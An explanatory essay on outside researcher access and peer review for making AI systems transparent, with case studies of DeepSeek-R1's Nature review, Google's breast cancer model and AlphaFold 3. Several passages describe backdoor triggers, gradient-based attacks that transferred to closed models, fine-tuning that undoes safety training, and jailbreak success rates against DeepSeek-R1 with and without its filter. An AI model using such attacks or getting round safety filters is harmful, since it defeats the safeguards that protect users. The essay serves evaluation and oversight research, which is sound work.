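# Outside researcher access and peer review as ways of making AI systems transparent

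## What outside experts can be shown, and why developers hesitate

Proactive transparency in artificial intelligence (AI) is disclosure that a developer arranges voluntarily and in advance, rather than in response to a complaint, lawsuit or accident. The developer may publish information about a system or let outsiders examine it. Most leading developers are companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and they keep their most capable models closed. Customers can send these models questions and read the replies, but they cannot see the weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how a model turns an input into an output. The training data usually stay private too.

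With a new model, a company normally publishes a system card, a report on what the model can do, how staff tested it and what safeguards surround it. System cards contain plenty of useful information, but the developer decides which questions to address and how to answer them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of the leading AI companies, points out that public information of this sort rarely includes the exact conditions of a test. Readers also can't tell whether the company softened a bad result or left it out. An outside expert can ask how the previous version did on the same test, what happens with the content filter switched off, and whether anyone tried harder to make the model misbehave but stopped for lack of time.

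Companies cannot publish some of the answers. Brundage and colleagues accept that companies have good reason to keep some information confidential, such as their analyses of how a model might help someone build a chemical or biological weapon. The public can either trust the company about this material or rely on an expert who reviews it in confidence and publishes a conclusion, much as a financial auditor does.

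Outside access is still a small part of most plans for making AI safer. In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) sorted 831 proposed measures from 13 policy frameworks and bills. Only 19 measures, from seven of the documents, concerned controlled access for outsiders, while 127 concerned internal or external testing and auditing. These counts suggest that many people who call for outside tests have not specified what the testers would need to see, though the paper warns that the number of proposals does not measure their worth.

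Experts outside the company can examine an AI system in two main ways. They can test the system itself if the company gives them access, or they can peer review a written account of it, usually without using the system.

### How peer review works

Peer review is the older and more settled of the two practices. It begins when researchers submit a manuscript to a journal. According to Springer Nature's guide *Publish an article*, the publisher's staff first check matters such as formatting, ethics, plagiarism and permissions. An editor then reads the manuscript and decides whether it is ready for review, and if the editor rejects it at this point, no outside experts review it.

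An editor who goes ahead with a paper then looks for reviewers, considering their expertise, experience and any apparent conflicts of interest. According to *Editorial process after submission*, from BMC, a publisher in the same group, reviewers judge whether the methods are sound and whether the data fully support the interpretation. They report to the editor, who accepts the paper, asks for minor or major revisions, or rejects it. Authors who revise send back a new version with replies to the criticisms. The editor may return it to the same reviewers or bring in others, and a complicated paper can go through several rounds.

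Until recently, readers of most journals saw only the published paper. Nature now also releases the reviewers' reports and the authors' replies for every research article it publishes that was submitted from 16 June 2025 (Nature, 2025). Authors had been able to opt into this since 2020. The change matters when the author is an AI company, because anyone can now read what the experts asked and what the company conceded.

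Reviewers have leverage only because the developer wants the paper published. They can ask for a missing experiment or a clearer description of the training data, and the editor can hold the paper back until the developer provides it. A developer that finds the request too intrusive can withdraw the manuscript and post it on its own website.

### Four kinds of access

Access has no such settled procedure, and the word can mean very different things. The table below, which follows one by Brundage and colleagues, lists four kinds. The first three are cumulative, so each includes everything in the row above it. A developer can combine the fourth, outside-the-box access, with any of the others.

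| Kind of access | What the outsider gets |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Sending inputs to the system and studying its outputs |
| Grey-box | A partial view of the model's operation as well: its written reasoning, the probabilities behind its words, or some of its activations (the values it computes while handling an input) |
| White-box | All activations, the weights and the architecture |
| Outside-the-box | Training data and training details, source code, documentation, logs and the organisation's own records; also versions of the model trained without refusals, and the means to fine-tune it |

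*AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), a report by the US government agency NTIA, points out that a researcher looking for unlawfully discriminatory outcomes may need only black-box access, meaning access to a system's inputs and outputs. The researcher could, for example, submit pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's ethnicity and compare the decisions.

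Grey-box access adds, for example, the output probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every candidate. Researchers who can see these probabilities can find a harmful continuation that was almost as likely as the text the model produced, without asking the same question a thousand times to see it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that the probabilities make test results less noisy.

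*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) illustrates white-box access with an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. By chatting with it, the auditor can collect conversations in which it seems to pander and others in which it doesn't. With access to the model's internal activations, the auditor can train a small classifier to guess from them whether the user has claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model is probably not carrying that information forward at all, which is much better evidence against pandering than a collection of harmless chats.

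The same paper gives a real example of outside-the-box access. Birhane and colleagues, and separately Thiel, searched datasets that many developers had used for training and found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Querying a finished model might have turned up some ugly outputs, but would not have revealed their source.

Authors define these categories differently. The table above counts a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, as grey-box access, but Charnock and colleagues say black-box testers sometimes get it too. Casper and colleagues classify fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, as white-box access, while Brundage and colleagues classify it as outside-the-box access. Readers therefore learn little from a report that claims only "grey-box access", and more from one that lists what the testers received.

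As of January 2026, outside evaluators had mostly black-box access. Brundage and colleagues found that most used the same public access as any customer and a few got early or additional access, but model internals, source code and training data remained almost entirely unavailable. A few evaluators have since gained deeper access through embedded assessments, such as those that METR, a non-profit evaluator, has carried out inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

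### Whether black-box access is enough

Casper and colleagues wrote their paper because the publicly known voluntary outside audits of closed models had consisted mainly of queries. Their objection starts with the number of possible inputs, which is far too large to test in full. Testers have to guess which inputs to try, and they miss rare failures. One such failure is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave only when a particular phrase or pattern appears. A finite set of queries can prove that a fault exists but cannot, without further assumptions, prove that a model has none.

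A tester who sees only the final output cannot tell whether the model declined a dangerous request or a separate filter blocked it. This matters because someone who stole the weights could run the model without the filter. A developer who knows the test questions can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain its decisions does not help much either, because language models' explanations tend not to match the process that produced their answers.

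A tester who has a model's weights can compute a gradient, which indicates what small change to the input would push the model furthest towards failure, and follow it step by step instead of guessing. Casper and colleagues report that researchers used this method to develop several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, leading closed models of 2023. The researchers worked out the attacks on an open model, whose weights they had, and found that they also worked on the closed ones. The example supports both sides of the argument over access, since the researchers used one model's weights but had no special access to the closed models they broke. An auditor who can fine-tune a model may also learn what it would do in the hands of someone determined to undo its training, because a small number of new examples can bring back harmful abilities that developers trained it not to display.

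Documents and data help auditors decide what to test for. If the developer's staff have already tested a model thoroughly for one danger, auditors can spend their time on another. If the people who rated the model's answers during training all came from one narrow group, auditors know which biases to look for first.

The paper concludes that auditors should state what access they had, because nobody can interpret their findings otherwise. It also concludes that white-box and outside-the-box access permit substantially more scrutiny than black-box access alone.

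Later work supports the second conclusion with respect to finding faults. Charnock and colleagues (2026) cite 2025 research by Che and colleagues as evidence that evaluators with access to a model's internal state attack it more effectively, and get more robust results, than evaluators limited to queries. The demand that auditors disclose their access has also gained support. Brundage and colleagues (2026) describe public reporting on outside tests as sparse and inconsistent, sometimes without naming the evaluators. Both the Charnock and Brundage papers propose graded levels so that readers can tell a light check from a deep one. Their agreement with the 2024 paper is not fully independent, because its first author, Stephen Casper, co-wrote both.

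The claim that inspecting a model's internals can show that it lacks a fault is less well supported. The chatbot example depends on interpretability, the study of what a model's internal computations mean, and Casper and colleagues themselves call its methods imperfect. If a classifier fails to find something in the activations, the information may be missing, or the classifier may be too crude. Brundage and colleagues reserve comprehensive interpretability work for the third of their four levels of assurance, and in January 2026 they judged that level not yet feasible.

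*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access, but it disagrees with Casper and his co-authors less than one might expect, because it treats such access as the minimum auditors need. It argues that documents and source code alone do not give concrete evidence of how a particular system behaves. Queries provide that evidence whatever the system's design, and they carry less risk than deeper access. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more. On the evidence so far, that depends on the claim being tested. Outsiders can often show with queries that a system discriminates, but a developer who wants them to confirm that a system is safe has to give them deeper access.

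### What researchers say they need

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed the model access used in 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers. Of the 37 papers from company laboratories, 26 studied only models to which their authors had internal access, as did one of the 18 academic papers. Of the other 17 academic papers, ten used openly available models, five used an API (an application programming interface, which lets a program query a model automatically), and two used a mix of methods.

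The sample leans towards companies by design, because the search started with the publications of five AI laboratories and then added papers that cited them. It therefore does not show who does most safety research. The difference in access between the two groups is harder to attribute to the sampling, and the interviews support it. Seven of the 12 researchers, all of them primarily academics, said that access largely decided which projects they took up. One had dropped whole projects for lack of access.

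Eight of the 12 complained of missing information about the models they studied. The paper cites a published case in which an author explained a model's odd behaviour by assuming that its developer had trained it with human ratings of its answers. After publication, several credible sources told the author that the developer had not, so the explanation no longer held. The experiment was sound, but the author lacked a fact that the developer could easily have supplied.

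The access researchers needed depended on the type of research. Those who measured what models can do could often manage with queries, though some expected queries to stop being enough as models improved. Those who worked on alignment, the effort to make a model act as its users and makers intend, usually had to fine-tune models. Interpretability researchers, one of whom said "you'd need everything", had to read and change a model's internals.

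Bucknall and Trager propose that companies build a research API, either separate from the service they sell or added to it. It would tell researchers which model they are querying and give them some information about how the company trained it. It would also show output probabilities, let researchers control how the model picks its words, and allow fine-tuning. Researchers could compare related models that differ in one respect, such as size, to isolate the cause of an effect. The API would keep old versions running so that experiments can be repeated. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) likewise calls for stable versions and deeper access. It also calls for a safe harbour for researchers and recommends that policymakers set up an access programme with an independent mediator, so that companies would not make all the decisions themselves.

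The idea behind the research API is structured access, a term that Bucknall and Trager take from Shevlane. The developer keeps the model on its own machines and controls how others use it through technical and often bureaucratic means. These controls are meant to stop users from doing harm with the system and from altering or copying it to escape the restrictions. Each researcher gets the least access that the project requires, and more trusted researchers get more. Casper and colleagues describe a far-reaching "de facto white-box" version, in which auditors can run any analysis they like on the model's internals but cannot copy the weights.

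### What each side stands to lose

Developers worry first about theft. A model's weights are numbers in a file, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Shallower access can leak secrets too. Charnock and colleagues cite 2024 work in which Carlini and colleagues used output probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture. Even plain answers are valuable to competitors, who can train a cheaper imitation on them. An evaluator who works for several companies may also carry know-how from one to the next without meaning to. Casper and colleagues fairly reply that employees may well be the greater risk here, since AI companies regularly recruit one another's researchers. Their argument is stronger for know-how than for weights, because a company cannot take back a leaked model.

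Outside access can also put at risk the privacy of people who are neither developers nor researchers. NTIA notes that an evaluator might need personal data about loan applicants to find out whether a system gives discriminatory advice on loans. Records of conversations with a chatbot can be even more intimate. Researchers have established ways to protect such material, including collecting less of it, disguising identities before storing it and submitting their plans to an ethics board. But the developer answers to its users if those protections fail.

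The remaining worry is that somebody will misuse outsiders' access or findings. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model and study its safety classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests or replies, learns how to get past them. A published account could serve as instructions, and a dishonest evaluator might use a version without refusals for a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues consider these dangers manageable with safeguards that other industries already use. They also list damage to the company's reputation, if worrying behaviour becomes public, among the security risks. Such damage harms the company but is not a security risk in the same sense, and an outsider will often have trouble telling which concern led a company to refuse access. Casper and colleagues expect developers to keep access narrow as long as no law requires otherwise.

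Researchers also have reasons for caution, including the risk of being sued. NTIA lists breach of copyright, breach of contract and evasion of a website's terms of service as claims a company might bring against someone who tests its product without permission.

Outside evaluators who are invited in rely on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money, as Brundage and colleagues observe, and they may not be invited back after a harsh report. The company also sets the practical terms. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to examine Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. Other evaluators have faced severe limits on the number of queries, or found that the company had changed the model halfway through the tests. The standards they could appeal to are new and loosely worded. The European Union's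 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks the companies that sign it to give evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. AEF-1, a standard from a forum of outside evaluators, sets minimum conditions for a test, including sufficient technical access. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies what kind of access an evaluator needs in which circumstances. *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, a summary by the British think tank RUSI of a meeting of around 40 specialists, describes current arrangements as fragmented, with no shared working definition of access.

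Publication is the third difficulty. Companies and evaluators nearly always negotiate their contracts privately and case by case, and Brundage and colleagues note that the public rarely sees the terms, including those on what the evaluator may publish. Some restrictions are hard to avoid. Bucknall and Trager suggest that companies share sensitive details only with researchers who promise not to pass them on, but they concede that this may limit what those researchers can publish. A promise that protects a trade secret can also keep the key evidence out of the paper. Secure hardware and well-drafted agreements can ease this conflict, but someone still has to decide what information can be released.

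The phrase "independent experts reviewed the system" can therefore mean anything from five days of queries to months of access to the company's files. Four questions help establish what a particular review involved.

1. What could the outsiders see? The kind of access, the versions of the model and the time allowed set a ceiling on what they could have found.
2. Who chose it? Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which auditors correctly approve a company's best-behaved model while a riskier one runs elsewhere in the building.
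3. What could they publish? A right to report bad news without the developer's consent is worth more than a right to report.
4. What was protected? It may have been a trade secret, a user's private messages, a method for getting round a safeguard or the company's good name, and these do not deserve equal protection.

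## DeepSeek-R1: a language model reviewed by Nature

DeepSeek, an AI company based in Hangzhou, China, released its R1 model in January 2025 together with a preprint, a paper posted online before peer review. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. This helps most with mathematics and programming. In the preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company reported that R1 performed about as well as o1, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time. The release sent US share prices down sharply, and much of the excitement was about how little R1 seemed to have cost.

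On 17 September 2025 Nature published a revised version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, by Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues. R1 is thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of Nature's news story. Two of the referees, Lewis Tunstall and Subbarao Kambhampati, have talked to journalists about the paper. Tunstall is an engineer at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models where anyone can download R1, and Kambhampati is a computer scientist at Arizona State University.

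### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a model it had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. It gave V3-Base problems with known answers and rewarded it for getting them right, a method called reinforcement learning. Developers usually train such a model to imitate many worked solutions first, but DeepSeek skipped that step. The resulting model, R1-Zero, reasoned well but mixed Chinese and English in ways that were hard to read. To make R1, DeepSeek added training on worked examples and further rounds of reinforcement learning.

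The model writes several answers to the same problem. On problems with a checkable answer, each one gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four answers out of 16 are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the high-scoring answers more likely and the others less likely.

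Kambhampati pointed out in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that the method needs a base model that already guesses fairly well, because a model has nothing to learn from if all its answers are wrong. If the training text for V3-Base, R1's base model, included solutions written by other companies' models, some of R1's ability may have come from them.

### What changed between January and September

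Scientific American reports that, in response to the referees, DeepSeek toned down its descriptions of the model as human-like and added technical details, including the kinds of data it had used and how safe the model was. The table compares the two versions. The referees may not have asked for every change, since the authors also had eight months to improve the paper on their own.

| Subject | January preprint | Nature version |
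|---|---|---|
| Rivals | The abstract claims performance comparable to OpenAI's o1 | The abstract names no rival; the supplement compares R1 with o1 and others |
| Reasoning behaviour | The abstract speaks of "powerful and intriguing reasoning behaviors" | The abstract lists self-reflection, verification and changes of strategy; the supplement adds a warning against reading human-like intelligence into them |
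| Training data | Less detail on the kinds of data | Counts and descriptions of the problems, but not the data themselves |
| OpenAI's outputs | Written before the accusation of copying became public | An admission that web pages in the training data contained such text, and a denial of deliberate use |
| Cost | No figure | $294,000 for the stages after V3-Base |
| Safety | None of the later comparisons with rivals | About ten pages of tests, with and without DeepSeek's safety filter |
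| Unseen problems | No results from 2025 contests | Results on a mathematics contest from 2025 |

Dates in the supplement confirm that some of this material is new. For example, DeepSeek took some of its safety data from a public leaderboard in April 2025, three months after the preprint.

### Where the training data came from

Guo and colleagues describe R1's training data in detail. For reinforcement learning, they list 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 coding problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 15,000 logic problems and 66,000 general prompts. They also report 804,745 worked examples, nearly half of them in mathematics, and explain how they made them. For instance, R1-Zero or an early version of R1 generated many solutions to each problem, and the team kept those that were correct and readable.

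The authors say much less about their sources. V3-Base was trained on "plain web pages and e-books", and the science and logic examples came from public textbooks and online repositories. The authors name two websites where they got programming problems, but they don't list the main sources or discuss copyright. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), gives the company zero for naming its largest public datasets and another zero for identifying its web crawler and explaining how site owners can opt out.

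An AI governance researcher made the same complaint in a commentary on the Nature paper, published in the journal Discover Artificial Intelligence. In *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover of Nature?*, which explains the commentary, the researcher likens the paper to a chemistry experiment whose authors won't say which reagents they used. The comparison is a bit harsh, because the supplement describes the data by type and quantity. But it does not say where the data came from, so readers cannot check it for bias or copyrighted work.

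Another worry about the data is contamination, because a model that saw a test's questions during training may remember the answers. DeepSeek removed any text that shared a ten-word sequence with a test question or its solution, including about six million texts in mathematics alone. DeepSeek concedes that this filter misses paraphrases, so scores on tests published before 2024 may still be too high.

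The 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, gives better evidence because it was held after R1 was trained. R1 solved 75% of the problems, compared with 79.8% on the 2024 edition. The 2025 result covers only 15 problems, but a model that had merely memorised the 2024 answers would have done far worse on them. Kambhampati, who remains unconvinced by benchmarks in general, told Science News that nobody can tell from a fixed set of problems whether a model reasoned its way to the answers or remembered them. The 2025 result partly answers this objection, though a model could still be reusing solutions to similar problems.

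### Whether DeepSeek copied OpenAI

In January 2025 the press reported that researchers at OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Such training could have let R1 learn quickly by imitating a stronger model's solutions, and it would have undermined the paper's main claim that R1 had learned to reason largely by trial and error.

DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. In the supplement, DeepSeek acknowledges that some of the web pages in V3-Base's training data contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which the base model may have picked up knowledge indirectly. The company says it did not include such text on purpose.

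The paper also reports an experiment on a model that cannot have learned from the reasoning of OpenAI's o1. Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model from another developer, came out in August 2024, a month before o1. DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning for about 10,000 steps. It then solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-trained version. On the 2025 contest the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%.

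So the method can work on a model that has never seen o1's output. The experiment does not show what was in R1's own training data, and its result may not hold for every small model. DeepSeek's researchers also report in the supplement that their early attempts with another seven-billion-parameter model brought no meaningful gain on the AIME. Qwen2-Math may have done better because its makers had specialised it in mathematics.

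The outside experts found DeepSeek's answer credible but could not confirm it. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Tunstall told Scientific American that he couldn't be completely sure, but that other laboratories' attempts to reproduce the work suggested that DeepSeek's method was good enough without OpenAI's examples. A referee can do little more than this, because settling the matter would require searching the training data and the company's records, and DeepSeek has not given this outside-the-box access.

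### What the $294,000 paid for

The training cost is the figure from the Nature version that travelled furthest, and it is easy to misread. DeepSeek arrived at it by counting the hours for which its graphics processors (GPUs) ran and assuming a rental price of $2 an hour:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Making the worked examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
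| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

DeepSeek used 512 GPUs for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, or roughly 101,000 GPU-hours. Readers can easily check this multiplication, but they cannot verify the 198 hours.

The largest cost that the $294,000 leaves out is that of V3-Base, the model DeepSeek trained further to make R1. V3-Base cost about $6 million, according to Scientific American, so the $294,000 is less than 5% of the combined total. The figure also excludes preparatory experiments, which DeepSeek ran on a smaller model and a different type of processor, and all costs other than computing, such as salaries and the cost of having people check the worked examples. Even so, the combined $6.3 million is well below the tens of millions of dollars that rival models are thought to have cost. The January claim that R1 was cheap holds up, but headlines about a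 $300,000 model compare the cost of only the last stage of R1's training with the full cost of rival models.

### The safety tests

The safety report is probably the most useful part of the new version, because DeepSeek tested R1 both with and without the filter it uses on its own service. The filter first searches conversations for words on a list of sensitive terms. If it finds one, it sends the exchange to another DeepSeek model, which checks it against written safety standards and can have the answer withdrawn. People who download the weights get the model without this filter.

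For one set of tests, the team wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. They then combined such questions with jailbreaks from a collection of 2,232. Jailbreaks are instructions designed to trick a model into ignoring its safety training. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the answers, and the team reports that GPT-4o's verdicts agreed with human ones in more than 95% of a sample. The table shows some of the results.

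| Model | Unsafe answers, plain questions | Unsafe answers, with jailbreaks | Refusals, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |

The American models' scores include whatever filters their makers use, so the fair comparison is with the second row. R1 does well there, although its low rate of unsafe answers under attack is largely due to refusals. The first row matters to everyone who runs a downloaded copy. With a jailbreak, the bare model gave an unsafe answer six times out of seven. DeepSeek recommends that developers who build on R1 add a similar filter, but it cannot make them do so.

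In places, the commentary in the published supplement is more favourable than the results justify. It says that R1 performs "exceptionally well" on questions about illegal and criminal behaviour. Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 28.9% of these questions, more than any other model in the comparison. The filter reduced the figure to 6.6%. Peer review did not prevent the claim from being published. A careful reader can check it against the numbers a page earlier, but someone who reads only the conclusions will get the wrong idea about the downloadable model.

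The critic in Discover Artificial Intelligence calls the safety evaluation thorough but objects that all of it is static, whereas real attackers keep looking for new ways in. The objection is partly unfair, since the jailbreak tests do imitate attackers. But the team prepared the jailbreaks in advance and combined them with the questions at random, while a determined attacker would adjust each attempt to the last reply. The tests also count objectionable answers but do not measure how much real help R1 would give somebody planning a cyberattack or making a weapon, which for some purposes is more important.

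### Describing the model as if it were thinking

The referees' objection to human-like language was about more than style, because readers can easily mistake R1's chain of thought for a record of something like human thought. R1 writes it in a chatty first person and sometimes writes "wait" before correcting itself.

In the supplement, Guo and colleagues now explain where much of the effect came from. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or to avoid pronouns. For R1, the team had people rewrite some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a natural conversational style, then had a language model rewrite more the same way. They trained R1 on the results because users liked them better. They describe this choice as "primarily product-driven", acknowledge that it may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and say that the vivid style mostly reflects their own engineering. Users could not have worked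 this out from chatting with R1 or from its weights alone.

Other claims of this kind remained in the paper. The authors counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" in R1-Zero's output and found that these words became five to seven times as frequent during training. They present this as growth in reflective behaviour. The abstract still describes self-reflection as emerging from reinforcement learning.

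Kambhampati, who had refereed the paper, continued to dispute this reading after publication. He pointed out to Science News that training rewards every word in a chain of thought that ends in a correct answer, including the detours and dead ends. This training therefore does not particularly encourage steps that reflect how the model reached the answer. He called it "strange" to train a system on outcomes alone and then believe that it has learned something about the process. The word counts don't answer this objection, because they measure how often the model writes "wait", not whether it then does anything different. The editor judged the work sound enough to publish, but that did not require every referee to accept the paper's interpretation.

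### What the referees could check

DeepSeek had made R1's weights public in January, so the referees could check its results more easily than those of a closed model. They, or anyone else, could run R1 on the published tests and compare the scores. The supplement gives the necessary settings, such as the test prompts and the number of answers sampled per question. Outsiders can also study the model's activations, fine-tune it or try new jailbreaks on it without asking permission. The main obstacle is hardware, since DeepSeek's example for running the full model uses 16 high-end processors. The company also released six smaller models trained on R1's outputs, the smallest with only 1.5 billion parameters.

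Outsiders cannot repeat the training because DeepSeek released code for running the model and a sample of its data, but not the full training set. Other laboratories can try the method on their own models and data, and Tunstall found their results encouraging. Those attempts test whether the method works, but they cannot confirm how many hours DeepSeek's processors ran or which texts V3-Base was trained on.

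Even the headline comparison with o1 rests partly on trust in OpenAI. Anyone can rerun R1's half of the comparison, but DeepSeek did not measure o1's half itself. Its researchers explain that o1 was hard to access from mainland China, so they copied its benchmark scores from the official reports of OpenAI, a competitor.

### How peer review compares with a system card

Nature argued for peer review of language models in "Bring us your LLMs", an editorial that accompanied the paper. Its main argument is that information flows only one way in a developer's own report, whereas in peer review referees can question the developer and an independent editor oversees the exchange. The editors also see peer review as a check on companies that pick the benchmarks on which their models look best.

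The R1 paper supports the main argument. In it, the company answered a damaging accusation on the record, explained the model's conversational style, and published test results that make its downloadable model look unsafe. A system card could contain all of this, but nobody outside the company can require it to. The paper gives weaker support to the point about benchmarks, because although six of the safety benchmarks were public, DeepSeek itself wrote the in-house questions, had them translated into 50 languages and assembled the jailbreaks.

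System cards have a large advantage in timing, because they come out while customers are deciding whether to use a model and there may still be time to fix a fault. Nature published its version of the R1 paper eight months after the model's release, when people had already downloaded the model 10.9 million times. A referee who found a serious danger could have delayed the paper but not recalled the weights. A journal article also describes one model at one time, so a company that releases several models a year would need a new review for each.

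Peer review does not guarantee full disclosure either. Nature published the R1 paper without the training data, and journals have accepted other important AI papers without the code. Referees also differ in what they ask for, so another group might have asked more about the sources of the data or accepted the human-like language.

Sun thinks that other companies should still submit their models, and Tunstall calls the R1 review "a very welcome precedent". He argues that without a norm of sharing much of this process publicly, it is very hard to judge whether such systems pose risks. Beyond publication, the critic in Discover Artificial Intelligence wants standard documentation of training data, ethics reviews by people from several disciplines, and independent audits, and faults the paper for never discussing who is responsible when the model produces something harmful. Journals could require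 the documentation themselves, but for an audit the developer would have to give someone access to its data and records, which DeepSeek did not have to do to publish in Nature.

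## Papers accepted without the code: breast cancer screening and AlphaFold 3

Anyone with enough hardware can run DeepSeek-R1 and check its scores, but Nature has also accepted AI papers whose readers could not run the system on their own computers. Two came from Google, one in 2020 on breast cancer screening and one in 2024 on AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of biological molecules. Both times, other scientists objected publicly that they could not check the results.

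### Google's breast cancer model

In January 2020, McKinney and colleagues at Google published *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*. Their system looks for signs of cancer in mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast. It consists of three neural networks, called the lesion, breast and case models. The team tested it on two large collections of past mammograms, one British and one American, with records of which women turned out to have cancer. They reported that the system outperformed radiologists in some settings and worked on populations other than those in its training data. They later called the work an initial proof of concept that would need extensive testing before any clinical use.

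The team released neither the trained model nor its training code. They explained that the code had "a large number of dependencies on internal tooling, infrastructure and hardware". They believed their written description was detailed enough for others to repeat the work with freely available software.

Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues disagreed in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence* (2020). They submitted their comment to Nature within about a month of the original paper, and the journal published it on 14 October 2020. Much of their case concerns hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training begins, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. Of the 16 settings they looked for across the three networks, the original paper gave seven, stated one unclearly and left out eight. It also omitted the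 settings for augmentation, the random changes engineers make to training images to help a model handle new ones. Anyone who rebuilt the system and got worse results would not have known whether Google's claims or their own guesses about the settings were wrong.

The critics accepted that patient records need protection, and suggested several ways to provide it while sharing more of the work. Google could publish the code even if it would not run elsewhere, with small artificial examples to show how it handled data. It could release the trained model, using differential privacy, a technique that limits what a model can reveal about any one patient. If the images had to stay private, Google could release the model's predictions alongside the correct diagnoses, so others could redo the statistics. At the very least, a few trained independent investigators should be able to see the data and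 verify the analysis. They wrote that without any of this, the paper amounted to "a promotion of a closed technology".

In a reply published the same day, McKinney and colleagues conceded that they had left out hyperparameters and supplied them in an addendum, along with more detail on augmentation. They answered the criticism about patient data well. The British images came from OPTIMAM, a database that Google had helped to fund and that any researcher can apply to use, and another group had already published results from it. The American images belonged to a hospital system whose ethics board had agreed to share them with Google only as a trusted party, so Google had no right to pass them on. The reply did not take up the suggestion of releasing the predictions instead.

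Google's case for withholding the code was weaker. The authors wrote that most of their work built on components Google had already made public, and that much of the rest was "of scant scientific value" because it moved data around and coordinated training on the company's own computers. They did not call the code a trade secret. Their description may be true, but small details in code can change results considerably, as the critics had pointed out. Readers who could not see the code had to take Google's word that it contained nothing important.

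The authors gave several reasons for withholding the trained model. Regulators commonly treat such software as a medical device, and people might misuse it if Google released it without regulatory oversight. Nobody had settled who would be liable for its mistakes. The weights might also reveal something about the patients in the training data. The authors also said that medical technology has to remain "a sustainable venture", which was the closest they came to a commercial argument. These are fair reasons not to release the model publicly, but they are much less persuasive as reasons not to let a few independent investigators test it under contract.

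Nature's reviewers and editor accepted the paper with half of the listed settings missing. Readers got the missing settings only because other scientists complained in print, and even then nobody outside Google could run the model.

### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2021, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein. Biologists could download the code and the model, and soon adapted both for purposes such as designing new proteins. Its successor, AlphaFold 3, can also predict how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, which matters for medicine because many drugs are small molecules that work by attaching to a protein. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) presented the new model in Nature on 8 May 2024. Its authors worked mainly at Google DeepMind and at Isomorphic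 Labs, a sister company that develops drugs.

To test predictions for small molecules, the AlphaFold 3 team used a public set of 428 structures that laboratories had already worked out by experiment. They counted a prediction as correct if the molecule lay, on average, within two ångströms (0.2 nanometres) of its true position. AlphaFold 3 did far better than Vina, a standard program for this task, although Vina received information from the solved structure and AlphaFold 3 did not. The test structures dated from 2021 or later, so the team trained a separate version of the model on data from before October 2019 to keep them out of its training data. The team also reported that the model got a molecule's handedness wrong in 4.4% of cases on this test, like a left-hand glove made for a right hand, and that it sometimes predicted structure in parts of a protein that have none.

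Abramson and colleagues disclosed more about their method than McKinney and colleagues had at first. All the scientific data used to train and test the model came from public sources. The supplement listed training settings and gave pseudocode, an outline of each algorithm that a person can follow but a computer cannot run. The team withheld the code and the weights, and Google instead offered a free website for non-commercial use, which allowed ten predictions a day and accepted only certain small molecules.

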